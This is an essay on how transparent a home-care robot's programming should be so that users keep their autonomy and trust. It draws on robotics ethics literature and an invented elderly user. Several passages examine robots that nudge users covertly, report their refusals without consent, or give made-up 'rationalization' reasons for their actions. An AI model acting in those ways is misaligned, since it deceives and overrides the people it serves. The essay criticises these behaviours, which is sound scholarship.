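# How transparent a robot's programming should be for users to keep their autonomy and trust

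## Robot controllers, user autonomy and trust

Robot transparency is the degree to which a given person can find out what a robot is doing, why, under whose rules and within what limits. Roboticists and ethicists have studied the subject since the early 2000s, and it now affects households because companies sell robots that walk around homes and pick things up. The concern is that people who cannot tell what controls a robot near them may lose some say over their own lives, and may rely on the robot more or less than they should. What a maker should disclose depends first on what there is to disclose, which varies greatly between robots.

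Suppose that Ruth, who is 81 and lives alone, has a home-care robot that brings her tablets from the kitchen cupboard to her chair every morning and evening. Ruth's robot is invented but plausible. In October 2025, the robotics company 1X opened orders for NEO, a humanoid home robot that costs $20,000. In the launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot*, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) listed fetching items among the things it would do from the first day.

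### Four kinds of controller

A robot's controller turns sensor readings and instructions into movement. Ruth sees a robot arm reach into a cupboard, and the movement would look much the same to her under any of four quite different controllers.

Written rules are the easiest to inspect. *What Does the Robot Think?* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2016) describes an example, R5, a small tracked robot at the University of Bath that runs on six "drives". Each drive has a priority and a releaser, a condition that must hold before the drive can act. The Sleep drive shuts the robot down temporarily to save its battery. Its priority climbs steadily until the robot has slept, but it can only start near an obstacle, so that nobody trips over R5 in the middle of the floor. Another drive halts the robot and signals for help when the motors draw too much current. Three others make it scan ahead while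 it moves, look for a human by body heat, and back away from anything too close. The lowest-priority drive, Roam, runs when the robot has nothing else to do.

A rule-driven medicine robot would have a longer list of similar rules, such as "at eight o'clock, open the cupboard" and "if the label does not match the prescription, stop and ring the pharmacy". A programmer with the file could read all of it and trace any movement to the rule behind it. Ruth could read it too if somebody put it into ordinary sentences. Watching the robot is a poor substitute for reading its rules. Wortham and Theodorou (2017), in *Robot transparency, trust and utility*, point out that even designers struggle to debug a complex robot from its behaviour alone.

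A learned controller gets its behaviour from training on data and stores the result as numerical weights. Many recent ones are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. According to 1X's *NEO* product page, NEO's learned model, Redwood AI, both learns chores and performs them. An engineer with the file can look up any weight in such a model, but that won't explain why the robot waited at the kitchen door. Other material, such as training recordings and test results, is readable, but the maker usually holds it. It also describes the robot's past behaviour, which is only a rough guide to how it will handle an unfamiliar box.

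In teleoperation, a person controls the robot from a distance. NEO's owners can schedule a 1X employee to take over chores the robot doesn't know, using a virtual-reality headset to see through its cameras. According to *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026), NEO did none of its tasks by itself when a Wall Street Journal reporter tried it. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, conceded that operators would do most of the work at first, The Jerusalem Post reported. The reasons for a teleoperated robot's movements are in the operator's head, though the company may also have a training manual and a log of the session. Unlike a set of weights, an operator can answer questions, but Ruth can only ask them if she knows an operator is there and has a way to reach them.

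Makers can also set written rules for a learned controller or a human operator. 1X has published such limits for NEO. Børnich told the press that NEO does not pick up hot, sharp or very heavy things, and Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that owners can close parts of the home to it. Owners can also refuse an operator access. Ruth's robot might have three rules: carry one dose at a time, stay out of the bathroom, and stop when she says stop. Anyone can read these rules, but they don't specify what the robot will do within those limits. Applying them may also depend on the learned controller they are meant to constrain. "Never carry anything hot" is clear, but if a learned model judges from camera images which cups are hot, Ruth can learn little from the rule about when it will fail.

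One robot may switch between these arrangements in an afternoon. In *1X NEO机器人手部大升级*, a July report for the Chinese technology site IT168, 钟 (2026) reports, citing Wired, that engineers had pre-programmed some of the movements in a NEO demonstration video and steered others live. In *Home robots can already walk*, published the same month, Vargas (2026) judged that NEO still needed to work reliably without moment-to-moment human control before it could handle everyday chores. So Ruth may need to know what is controlling her robot at a given moment, which a general product description will not tell her.

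### Three sources of opacity

In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell distinguishes three forms of opacity, or lack of transparency, in systems such as spam filters, credit scoring and fraud detection: deliberate secrecy by a company or state, technical illiteracy, and opacity that comes from the nature of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they work. These forms apply readily to robots. Ruth's robot may be opaque to her because the maker keeps its rules confidential, because she cannot read the code the maker gave her, or because even the maker's own engineers cannot tell why the arm hesitated over the blue box.

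These causes need different remedies. Publishing the program only addresses secrecy. If Ruth lacks the expertise to read it, she needs a plain-language explanation or an adviser who can read it for her. Neither helps if the maker does not understand the program either. A company that published every weight of its learned controller would give up its secrets without helping Ruth understand the robot any better.

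| Controller | Secrecy | Lack of expertise | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | The maker may keep the rules private | Ruth needs a plain-language version | Slight with six drives; grows as rules multiply and interact |
| Learned controller | The maker may keep weights, training data and test results private | Ruth cannot interpret them unaided | Defeats the maker as well |
| Remote operator | The company may not reveal that a person is in control | Slight: an operator can give reasons in ordinary words | People cannot always account for their own choices |
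| Rules round a learned controller | The maker may keep either layer private | Ruth can follow the outer rules if they are in plain language | The maker cannot fully account for movements inside the rules |

Expertise also varies from person to person, so the definition of transparency has to mention "a given person". In Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2* (2017), Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, writes that an elderly relative does not need to understand a care robot the way its repair engineer does. He lists five groups who should have transparency, from users to accident investigators, and expects each to need it in a different form.

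### Where the demand for transparency came from

The best-known statement that robots should be transparent came out of a British retreat on robotics in September 2010. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder of research, held it with its counterpart for the arts and humanities. Bryson recalls in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016) that the academics had little guidance and no duty to produce anything, but wanted something to show for their time. They wrote five rules, which went online in 2011 and which Boden, Bryson and colleagues published formally in *Principles of Robotics* (2016). The rules address the people who design, sell and use robots. The group thought Isaac Asimov's fictional laws were wrong to address the robots themselves, because responsibility always lies with humans.

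Under the fourth rule, designers should not make robots deceptive to exploit vulnerable users; "instead their machine nature should be transparent". The group was thinking of companionship, where a manufacturer could easily exploit an owner's attachment to a robot toy by claiming that the toy has needs that cost money. Anyone who owns or deals with a robot should therefore be able to find out what it really is and perhaps what its maker built it to do. The group found this the hardest of the five rules to phrase. It did not settle how people would get this information, but considered bar-codes or a public register of what each robot does. It also asked whether some things should stay closed, having discussed what amateur hackers might do with open-source robot software. The rules were never law, though BS 8611, the British Standard on the ethical design of robots, incorporates them.

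Disclosing a robot's "machine nature" tells the user little. Ruth's robot could announce every morning that it is a machine without telling her any of the rules it follows. The fourth rule guards against users mistaking a machine for a person, but teleoperation creates the opposite risk, that they mistake a remote human operator for a machine. An opinion piece in The Robot Report, a trade publication, urged 1X to embrace remote work in homes and eldercare, and said the company would have to be upfront about when a person is in control.

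Three Bath researchers, Robert Wortham, Andreas Theodorou and Joanna Bryson, turned the principle into something engineers could build to. They argue that the burden falls on designers because people interpret robots with abilities that evolved among people and animals, and the assumptions behind those abilities may not hold for robots. Users will form some picture of how a robot works whatever the designer does, and they can be misled or even injured if that picture is wrong. Wortham and colleagues therefore call transparency a "fundamental design requirement".

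Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017), in *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*, tried to specify what the EPSRC's transparency requirement demands. They objected that a maker could satisfy its wording with technical documents on a website, which the user would have to find, read and understand. Earlier researchers had used "transparency" to mean that a system reports how error-prone it is, or that it raises an alert when it behaves abnormally. Both ideas cover only exceptional circumstances, and an alert is no use when the robot fails to detect its own misbehaviour. Under the definition by Theodorou et al., a user should be able to request accurate interpretations of the robot's capabilities, goals, progress towards those goals, sensory inputs and reliability, along with reports of unexpected events, all in a form humans can understand.

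Giving users an accurate interpretation of the robot R5's goals was practical because its planning software reports the status of every element of its plan as it runs. A live display of these reports showed viewers the same plan that controlled the robot, and in a pilot study with 45 people it gave them a more accurate picture of the robot. A learned controller has no such plan to display, so an accurate interpretation of its goals is much harder to supply.

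### Autonomy, control and trust

Engineers call a robot autonomous when it operates independently, as 1X does when it advertises that NEO "works autonomously by default". In ethics, user autonomy is a person's ability to direct their own life by their own reasons, and a more independent robot can increase or reduce it. Boden and colleagues describe a case close to Ruth's, in which a robot that cares for a vulnerable person might usefully collect information round the clock and send it to a hospital. Designers must weigh that benefit against the person's right to privacy and to control their own life, which includes refusing treatment. Suppose Ruth skips her evening tablet because it makes her dizzy and she would rather have sore knees. Her doctor may think this unwise, but it is still her decision, made for her own reasons. A robot that returns with the tablet every ten minutes, or reports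 the refusal to her daughter without telling Ruth, interferes with that decision.

The sense of agency is the feeling of being in control of one's actions and their results. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire, which records the feeling but not whether the person is actually in control. *Robot Transparency, Trust and Utility* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2016) describes a study of a robotic television assistant, by Meerbeek and colleagues, that linked more expressive and informal behaviour in the robot to a stronger impression of control among users. Such behaviour gives users no actual control, so if it can strengthen the feeling, a high questionnaire score is weak evidence that users control the robot.

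Ruth could easily feel in charge of her robot without controlling the things she would care about most. She has chosen its voice and name, and it comes when she asks for her tablets, but the maker's software determines how often it returns after a refusal and whom it notifies. Conversely, she may feel pushed about in her own kitchen by a robot that is only following a schedule she set three weeks ago and has since forgotten.

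A similar distinction separates trust, which is the user's willingness to rely on the robot, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the robot. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (Mazzola, Ali and colleagues, 2025) defines trustworthiness as the property that makes an agent a well-placed target for trust because of its capacities, reliability, safety, appearance and social behaviour. Appearance is an odd inclusion, since NEO's soft knitted suit may make people warm to it without making it any better at reading labels. Trust also depends on the user and the setting, so it can't be inferred from the robot's merits alone. Overtrust is more trust than the robot deserves, and undertrust is less.

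Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how reliable the robot is in the situation at hand. Theodorou and colleagues describe a user who has a mental model of the system, relies on it within its capabilities and knows its limits. The situation matters because a robot can be more reliable in some conditions than in others. Suppose Ruth's robot brings the right packet of tablets 999 times in 1,000 by morning light, but only 800 times in 1,000 under the weak kitchen lamp in the evening. With one trip of each kind a day, its overall success rate is about 90 per cent. If she knows only that figure, she will worry too much in the morning and too little in the evening. With calibrated trust, she would take the morning tablets with little checking and read the label every evening.

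Even a sensible user can overtrust a robot. Ruth's robot may have brought the right packet forty evenings in a row when the pharmacy changes the box, and nothing in her experience would warn her that it might now make a mistake. Undertrust also does harm. Theodorou and colleagues imagine elderly patients who are afraid of a health-care robot, refuse to use it and miss their treatment. In a milder case at an American community hospital in 2006, nurses kept wondering whether the robots were behaving as intended or the nurses had made a mistake, and some mistook correct behaviour for a fault.

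Wortham and colleagues doubt that more transparency simply produces more trust, since one can argue just as well that people need trust only where transparency is lacking. Calibrating trust can also mean either raising or lowering it. If somebody tells Ruth about the kitchen lamp, she should trust her robot less in the evenings than she did before.

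## Why hidden control may cost users autonomy and trust

Hidden control might harm Ruth in three ways. Her robot's program may make choices that should be hers, influence her without her noticing, and leave her with no grounds for her trust in it. Philosophers and roboticists have developed an argument for each harm, and a robot maker could fully answer one argument without addressing the other two.

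### Choices made for the user

When Ruth refuses her evening tablet, the robot's program determines whether it tries again later, tells her daughter or does nothing. Each option, including doing nothing, strikes a balance between her health and her privacy. In *Technology as Moral Proxy* (2015), the philosopher Jason Millar argues that a device in this position acts as a moral proxy. In medicine, a moral proxy is a person, often a relative, who makes decisions for a patient who cannot. Millar's main example is an implanted defibrillator, which shocks the heart when it detects a dangerous rhythm. While it is on, it will try to revive the patient even if she no longer wants to be revived. Leaving it on is therefore an end-of-life decision, and the patient in Millar's example can't change the setting herself.

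Applied to Ruth, the argument runs as follows:

1. Whether to report a refused tablet depends on how much privacy matters compared with health, and reasonable people disagree about that.
2. A competent adult has the right to settle such questions about her own life.
3. The robot's program settles this one every time she refuses.
4. If Ruth doesn't know about the setting, or can't change it, somebody else chose the answer.
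5. So a hidden setting takes away a decision that was hers to make.

The argument doesn't assume that the robot has moral views, so it holds even if machines are neutral tools and only people can do moral wrong. Somebody at the company chose the setting, perhaps an engineer who thought of it as a notification preference. Millar warns engineers against this sort of accidental paternalism, where paternalism means overriding or bypassing people's choices for their own good.

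*The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics* (Ghosh, Liedo and Riek, 2024) uses the term "robot-mediated paternalism". *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025), a survey on how much control people feel they have over household robots, gives the definition: the robot acts in ways meant to benefit the user, who may not know the objective or may not agree with it. Disclosure tells users the objective but doesn't resolve any disagreement with it. If Ruth learns that the robot reports every refusal to her daughter, she is better informed, but she still can't stop the reports.

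Millar holds that leaving the user out of the decision is paternalistic even when the setting happens to match what she wants. That seems right about who made the decision, though Ruth has clearly lost less if she would have picked the default herself. But Maas argues in *Freedom in the Digital Age* that developers of healthcare AI can dominate the people who use it, partly through how decision-making power is distributed. A maker that can rewrite the reporting rule in next month's update has power over Ruth even while the current rule suits her.

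Someone who doesn't work for the robot's maker may also override Ruth. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) describes someone who buys or designs a system to help another person and puts that person's safety above her privacy, though she would put privacy first. She may go along with it because she depends on the buyer. If Ruth's daughter paid for the robot and does the shopping, Ruth's agreement to the reports is weaker evidence of what she wants than it seems.

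The right to settle such questions can't extend to every line of the program. Ruth has no particular claim to set the speed of the robot's arm, and asking her about hundreds of settings would itself be an imposition. In *The Ethics of Inherent Trust in Care Robots for the Elderly*, Poulsen, Burmeister and Kreps propose that designers would fix whatever serves "intrinsic" values, such as safety and wellbeing, and the robot would adapt to each patient's ranking of "extrinsic" ones, such as privacy and independence. The arm's speed is clearly for designers to set, but a refused tablet is harder to classify, and a designer who treats it as a safety matter has already decided the question that Ruth wanted to decide. Millar's later test, in *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making*, looks more useful here because it requires user input only in hard moral cases.

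Safety is also the usual reason for keeping patients away from the controls. Millar accepts that devices should guard against accidents, but denies that this justifies guarding against a competent person's deliberate choice. But Ruth may not be competent every evening. An infection could leave her confused for a week, and a robot that always obeyed her would then serve her badly. She could plan for this by telling the robot to ring her daughter if she refuses twice and doesn't know what day it is. The decision would still be hers, but she could make it only if somebody had told her she had the option.

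The argument gets weaker the more a decision affects other people. Millar also applies it to a self-driving car that must either hit a child who has fallen in front of a tunnel or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Writing for Robohub, he asks why designers should answer such a personal question instead of drivers. But the child's life is at stake too, and the child cannot choose the car's setting. A refused painkiller affects almost no one but Ruth, so her case supports user control much better than the car does. If the robot noticed that she had left the gas on in a block of flats, her neighbours would have a say too.

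Even a maker that sincerely wants to act for Ruth must decide how much risk to take on her behalf. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma distinguishes machines that act as proxies for individual users from machines that act for designers, distributors or regulators, and shows that the two roles can call for different programs. If the robot can't read a smudged label, it can wait for the pharmacist, which leaves Ruth uncomfortable for two hours, or hand over a packet that is 99 per cent likely to be right. If the wait counts as a harm of 2 and a wrong tablet as a harm of 100, guessing has an expected harm of 1, so a company that averages over thousands of homes would program the robot to guess. But Ruth bears the risk herself, and may sensibly prefer two uncomfortable hours to any chance of the wrong tablet. She could watch the robot for months without working out which attitude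 to risk the company had built in.

### Influence the user does not notice

A robot can also influence Ruth's decision while the decision remains formally hers. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised the word "nudge" for a feature of the setting in which people choose that predictably changes their behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing the financial incentives. A harmless example is a cash machine that returns the card before the money so that customers don't forget the card. Borenstein and Arkin, in *Robotic Nudges*, ask whether designers may build companion robots that nudge their owners.

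They expect a robot to be better at this than a phone because it has a body. It can cross its arms, tilt its head or tap someone on the shoulder, and they cite some evidence that people comply more readily with a robot that shows emotion when it makes a request. Calboli (2022), in *Robot nudgers. What About Transparency?*, adds that a robot can nudge indirectly by moving things, such as by rearranging the pantry. Ruth's robot might droop when she refuses a tablet, or leave the tablet beside her tea, where she is likely to swallow it out of habit.

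Put formally, the argument is:

1. Ruth's choices are fully her own only if she could notice and resist deliberate attempts to influence them.
2. Some nudges work through automatic habits of mind, so people seldom notice their effect.
3. A robot can apply such nudges in her home all day and fit them to her in particular.
4. So a robot that nudges covertly can direct Ruth's choices without forbidding her anything.

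The demand that Ruth be able to notice and resist influence covers only deliberate attempts to steer her. It might seem excessive if it covered all influence, since people influence one another constantly and the tablets have to go somewhere. A robot that puts the tablets by the tea because there is space on the table is not part of such an attempt. But if the maker tested six positions and chose the one that got people to swallow the most tablets, it is trying to steer her, and Ruth would probably like to know. Plain reminders are also exempt. "It's eight o'clock and you haven't had your tablet" gives her a fact she can act on as she likes, and Calboli, following the philosophers Hausman and Welch, does not count repeating information as a nudge.

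A better defence of nudging is that people forget things and act against their own interests, and a nudge may help them get what they wanted anyway. Borenstein and Arkin distinguish weak paternalism, which prevents self-harm that a person would have avoided with more knowledge or a clearer mind, from strong paternalism, which overrides a voluntary choice, as motorcycle helmet laws do. Thaler and Sunstein regard nudging as weak because it blocks no options. But a gentle method can still be used to override a choice. If Ruth has forgotten her tablet, the robot's droop helps her do what she meant to do. If she has refused it because it makes her dizzy, the same droop works against an informed choice. This defence therefore applies only if the robot can tell forgetting from refusing.

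Some nudges are meant to benefit people other than the user. Borenstein and Arkin are mostly interested in robots that would make people behave better towards others, such as one that taps a working parent on the shoulder because a child has been alone with the television for hours. They recognise that this goes beyond paternalism, which is already controversial. A robot that nudged Ruth to ring her lonely brother might do some good, but her own welfare couldn't justify the nudge.

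Telling Ruth about the nudge may not be enough to protect her autonomy. Calboli's account suggests that she needs to be able to detect the intervention, recognise its aim, recognise its influence on her decision and resist it. A picture of a fly in a urinal meets all four conditions, because men see it, understand it and can aim elsewhere. But when a health service books a vaccination appointment by default, people may know that it did so and why, yet be unable to tell how far the booking influenced them, which makes the influence hard to resist. If a leaflet in the robot's box mentions "expressive behaviours that support adherence", Ruth can detect the nudge in principle, but when the robot droops at eight in the evening, it may influence her just as much.

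Control makes more difference. Borenstein and Arkin describe three designs. Under "opt in", the robot nudges only in ways the user has deliberately selected. Under "opt out", it nudges until the user changes the setting, and under "no way out", the user can avoid the nudges only by declining to buy or use the robot. The opt-out design is weak because it relies on people's tendency to stick with whatever they start with, which many nudges also exploit. Opting in avoids this problem. Ruth may switch the droop on because she knows that she is forgetful and soft-hearted. She is then using it on herself, as she might put an alarm clock across the room, and it is hard to see how this reduces her autonomy.

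Calboli raises a difficult case for this view, in which a severely overweight man asks his robot to nudge him secretly and irrevocably because he believes any disclosure would spoil the effect. Calboli compares this to selling oneself into slavery, which John Stuart Mill thought a free person could not do. The problem is mainly that the man could not withdraw his request. Ruth could reasonably ask the robot to stop announcing each nudge, as long as she could ask about the nudges later and end the arrangement.

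Constant disclosure also has drawbacks. It could fill every evening with tiresome announcements, and people who feel watched sometimes do the opposite of what the watcher wants, an effect psychologists call reactance. Calboli considers letting the robot learn which mixture of nudging and disclosure works best on each user. This is dangerous if "works" is poorly defined. The robot could learn to mention its nudges when Ruth was least likely to notice, which would make it fully transparent on paper without protecting her.

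### Trust without evidence

The argument from trust does not depend on anybody steering Ruth or deciding for her. It would apply to a robot that did exactly what she asked:

1. Trust in a robot is warranted only if the person has evidence that it is reliable at the task in hand.
2. If Ruth can't see what controls the robot, and nobody gives her other evidence, she has none.
3. So her trust is a matter of luck, even if the robot never makes a mistake.

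Some people seem willing to trust a robot without knowing how it makes decisions. In 2017, Poulsen, Burmeister and Kreps surveyed 102 people online about an imaginary robot that delivers medicine to older people, described as having a mostly untested form of "consciousness". Four of the 12 elderly respondents said they would trust the robot inherently, without needing to understand how it made its decisions, compared with 16 per cent of younger participants. Yet ten of the 12 wanted to be able to change how it made those decisions, and the other two were undecided. The researchers call the trust "clearly unfounded", since the robot did not exist, and suspect that some older people are desperate enough for care to accept whatever is offered. But four people are too few to support much of a theory, and they may have assumed, as people do with refrigerators and cars, that nobody would sell a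 medicine robot without testing it.

That assumption is defensible, and it leads to the main objection. People ride in lifts they couldn't repair and let surgeons operate on them without understanding the procedure. Their trust is justified by a record of success, backed by inspectors and licensing boards, and a wiring diagram would add little. The philosopher Alex London has argued along these lines about medicine, where doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Careful trials can show that a treatment works even when nobody can explain why. Likewise, a tested record may justify Ruth's trust better than an explanation would, especially if the robot uses a learned controller and she couldn't check the explanation.

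The objection succeeds against the view that warranted trust requires seeing the program, but it doesn't defeat the argument itself, because a robot's record is also evidence. The record has to be a good one, though, and Ruth can't compile that by herself. Forty faultless evenings are too few, because a robot that brought the wrong packet one time in 14 would still have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through them without a mistake, since (13/14)<sup>40</sup> is roughly 0.05. To rule out an error rate above one in 1,000 with the same confidence, she would need about 3,000 faultless trips, or more than eight years of evenings. A company with 1,000 robots in similar homes could record that many trips in three days. Ruth therefore depends on somebody else to gather the figures, count the failures honestly and tell her.

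A record also covers only the conditions that produced it, so a new version of the controller or a new pharmacy box can put it out of date. Some knowledge of how the robot works helps here. An engineer who knew that it recognised packets mainly by colour could predict trouble with the new box before anybody took the wrong medicine. The lift passenger benefits from such knowledge indirectly, because an inspector understands the cable even if the passenger doesn't.

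The comparison with surgeons has another gap, because even a surgeon with a superb record asks before operating. If Ruth's robot promptly and accurately reported every refused tablet to her daughter, it would be doing something Ruth never agreed to with perfect reliability, so reliability figures can't resolve the complaint about delegated choices.

### Demanding more of machines than of people

Ruth's previous carer might have been a nurse whose reasoning was also hidden from her. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. They review evidence that much human decision-making has serious transparency problems of its own. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets their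 argument out in order to reject it:

1. Opaque machines are no less transparent than people when they make decisions.
2. If that is so, it is a mistake to complain that opaque machines should be more transparent.
3. So the complaint is a mistake.

Even if people are as opaque as machines, the conclusion is doubtful. Both might need to improve, and in healthcare people often have to give reasons and keep notes because nobody can see what they are thinking. Opacity may also be more dangerous in one than in the other. A nurse who misreads labels puts her own patients at risk, while a fault in a shared controller could affect every home that runs it on the same evening. Ruth has spent 81 years learning how people go wrong and can often tell when a nurse is tired, but she has no such experience of learned controllers. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh also defend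 a higher standard for algorithms in certain kinds of situation.

The objection does rule out some demands. It would be odd to reject a robot because nobody can fully explain what caused each arm movement, since no nurse could do that either. Zerilli et al. do not deny that transparency matters, so the dispute is largely about how much to require. Those who would relax the standard often assume that the machine performs better. An article for the British Psychological Society discusses researchers who think it may be harmful to demand more transparency from inscrutable algorithms than from less accurate people. According to the article, a solid record would ease concerns, but somebody must first provide clear evidence of the greater accuracy in each field. For a medicine robot, that means comparing its errors with the nurse's, or with Ruth's when she fetches her own tablets.

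### Trust through good company

In *Care Robot Transparency Isn't Enough for Trust*, Poulsen, Burmeister and Tien (2018) discuss a study whose participants expected a care robot's ethical decisions to be transparent, although nobody expects to inspect a human carer's thoughts. The participants wanted this transparency only when they didn't know the specifics of an interaction between the robot and a person. Poulsen and colleagues conclude that people learn whom to trust by dealing with them and watching what they do. Patients can trust a carer who consistently gives good care to keep doing so, and the same may be true of a robot. The researchers recommend building sociable elements into care robots and doubt that transparency mechanisms will increase trust much.

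This advice combines watching a robot give good care with responding to its sociable behaviour, and the two should be treated differently. Watching the robot provides evidence, with the limits of any small record. Ruth can also learn something from a nurse's warmth, because it usually comes from concern for her, and a concerned nurse is more likely to check the label. She can't learn this from a robot's warm voice, because a designer can add one to a machine that checks labels badly.

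*Who Should I Believe?* (Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2025) studies users' decisions when a home healthcare robot contradicts human memory, and varies how transparent and how sociable the robot is. Imagine that Ruth remembers taking her tablet and the robot offers her another. A friendly manner might persuade her to take it, which could harm her if she was right. She needs to know the basis of the robot's claim, for example that it has no record of opening the cupboard since breakfast. She could then remember that she took the tablet from a spare strip in her handbag.

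In *Robot Mindreading and the Problem of Trust*, the philosopher Andrés Páez worries that a sociable design may itself keep users from understanding how a robot works. He uses "robot mindreading" to mean explaining a robot's behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to it. Designers encourage this with human-like faces, speech and reasons because it makes robots easier to deal with. The result may be what he calls subjective trust, which grows out of rapport. Objective trust depends on understanding how the robot reaches its decisions, and the features that produce rapport tend to hide this.

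Páez's clearest example is a technique called AI rationalization, which generates the explanation a person might have given for doing the same thing. Its inventors did not intend it to describe the actual decision process. Ruth's robot might tell her, "I waited because you looked tired", when it had waited because its camera could not find the door handle. She would find the answer natural and kind but learn nothing about the door. Páez writes that "we have created lying robots", though he also considers the reply that people give each other made-up reasons all the time and manage well enough.

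He admits that the evidence for his worry is thin. Brain-imaging evidence is mixed on whether people respond to robots much as they respond to minds. In a 2011 meta-analysis he cites, the robot's characteristics, especially its performance, had the largest influence on trust, while the few studies of human attitudes found that these had only a small effect. If people seldom attribute minds to robots, or don't trust robots more when they do, designers who pursue that effect are giving up transparency for very little benefit.

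He also does not claim that the two goals are incompatible. Wortham and colleagues maintain that a robot can be emotionally engaging while staying transparent about being a machine. There may be exceptions, such as therapy, where revealing too much about a robot's workings could make it less effective, according to the research summary in HRI Value Compass' *Privacy*. In such cases, Páez would weigh the illusion's usefulness against its risks, and he would tolerate more opacity in a companion that only chats. He thinks that in medicine, the reasons a robot gives must match the process that produced the decision. Ruth's robot handles drugs, so by his standard it should not make up reasons for the sake of being pleasant.

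### Seeing, controlling or testing the program

The argument from delegated choice mainly supports giving users control. Ruth needs to be told, in words she understands, that the robot has a rule about refused tablets, and she needs to be able to change it. Seeing the source code would not help her. If she could not change the settings, an open program would give her no more control than a secret one. Muralidharan and Savulescu make a related argument about algorithms in general, that something other than open inner workings better serves goals such as trustworthiness and the ability to contest a decision.

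Nudging is the strongest reason for somebody to inspect a robot's programming. Ruth can't do this herself, because the nudges that matter most are the ones she doesn't notice. An expert would have to look for them, and if the controller was learned, the expert may need to examine its training. If the maker rewarded the controller for tablets swallowed, it might learn the droop without anybody writing a rule for it. Once an expert has found a nudge, Ruth needs to hear about it in time to resist it, and she needs a switch to turn it off.

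Warranted trust by itself requires only evidence of reliability, and most of that evidence can come from tests that don't look inside the controller. When conditions change faster than anyone can test, the engineer or inspector, rather than Ruth, needs access to the controller's inner workings. Ruth needs their findings in a form she can use, such as a warning that the robot has trouble with new packaging.

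## Disclosing a robot's rules and letting users change them

IEEE 7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, sets out what information different people should get about a system. Ruth wants to know whether her robot will ring her daughter, the inspector who certifies the robot wants its test results, and an engineer looking into a wrong dose wants a log of the minutes before it. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE, 2022) published the standard in March 2022, and its drafters knew of no earlier standard on the subject. It applies to chatbots and driverless cars as well as robots, and explicitly includes care robots, systems that use machine learning, and the data used to train them.

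### Who should be told what

*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft standard that defines transparency as the transfer of information to someone with a stake in the system. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of an action or decision, and presented in a form that is meaningful to the recipient. It can come from the designers or the system itself, so a printed manual counts.

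The draft distinguishes five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has its own transparency scale, from 0 (none) to 5. A well-designed robot in 2021 would already have roughly met level 1. The higher levels are deliberately harder to meet, and some depended on unfinished research.

For users, level 1 is a manual explaining how the robot will behave in different circumstances, and level 2 is an interactive version, such as a simulation. At level 3 the robot can answer "why did you just do that?", and at level 4 it can answer "what would you do if…?". One of the drafters' examples for level 4 is what the robot would do if the user forgot to take her medicine, which is close to what Ruth wants to know. They left level 5 undefined. In most groups a higher level includes the lower ones, but the user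 levels are independent, so a robot could answer questions and still come without a manual.

Before building a robot, its maker can use the scales to write a specification that gives a level for each group and the reason for choosing it. Once the robot exists, an assessor can use them to record which levels it reaches and on what evidence. The maker should base its choice of levels on an ethical risk assessment of how the robot might hurt, mislead or expose people. Winfield and colleagues illustrate the specification with an invented company that is adapting its robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals. The company specifies levels 1 and 2 for users and explains that it does not need 3 or 4 because the cleaner does only a few things, and lights and sounds can indicate all of them.

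Ruth's robot needs more than that. Its specification and a later assessment might look like this:

| Group | Level specified | What the maker must provide | Level found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1, 3 and 4 | A manual, and answers to "why" and "what if" questions | 1 and 3: the robot can't answer "what if" questions |
| Public and bystanders | 2 | A robot that identifies itself as a machine, and information for visitors about what it records | 2 |
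| Safety certifiers | 3 | A description of the robot, evidence of how the maker validated it, and a simulation | 2: there is no simulation |
| Accident investigators | 4 | A time-stamped log in a standard format, including high-level decisions and the reasons for them | 3: the log gives no reasons |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | Certified quality management and an ethical risk assessment | 2 |

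The maker would have to defend each choice in the second column. It might leave out level 2 for users because Ruth has no computer, and include level 4 because she needs to know what happens when she refuses a tablet before she refuses one. The assessment then shows that the maker has not delivered the feature she needs most.

An advertisement could hide that gap. Under the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so Ruth's robot would comply with only a suitable manual. Winfield and colleagues say that it would be misleading to state only that a system complies, and that the proper description is the full assessment for every group.

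For bystanders, level 1 requires an autonomous system to identify itself as autonomous at the start of any interaction. Like the EPSRC's fourth rule, this requirement does not cover remotely controlled robots.

### Whether anyone understood

An assessor only has to check whether the required feature is present, so a manual in small print that Ruth never opens could earn level 1. The definition of transparency calls for a form meaningful to the recipient, but none of the user levels, as Winfield and colleagues summarise them, involves asking users anything.

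The standard has the same limit when researchers build to it. *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* reports an experiment in which one condition followed IEEE 7001's specifications for non-expert users and bystanders. The robot gave more and better information and gestured as it spoke, and there were signs in the room. It takes a separate test to find out how much of this information people took in.

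Such a test could be simple. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) treats a robot as more transparent if it gives cues that help people anticipate what it will do next. Somebody could describe ten situations to Ruth, ask what the robot would do in each, and compare her answers with what it does. If she is wrongly sure that it rings her daughter after a refusal, the maker knows which page of the manual to rewrite. Repeating the questions a month later would show whether she had remembered.

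More transparency can also make people over-confident in a model, as explanation features did in a study that Winfield and colleagues cite. They report that the drafters debated whether a plain log is enough or people need an explanation. An explanation is easier to follow, but the system has to interpret its own behaviour to produce one, which may introduce errors or bias.

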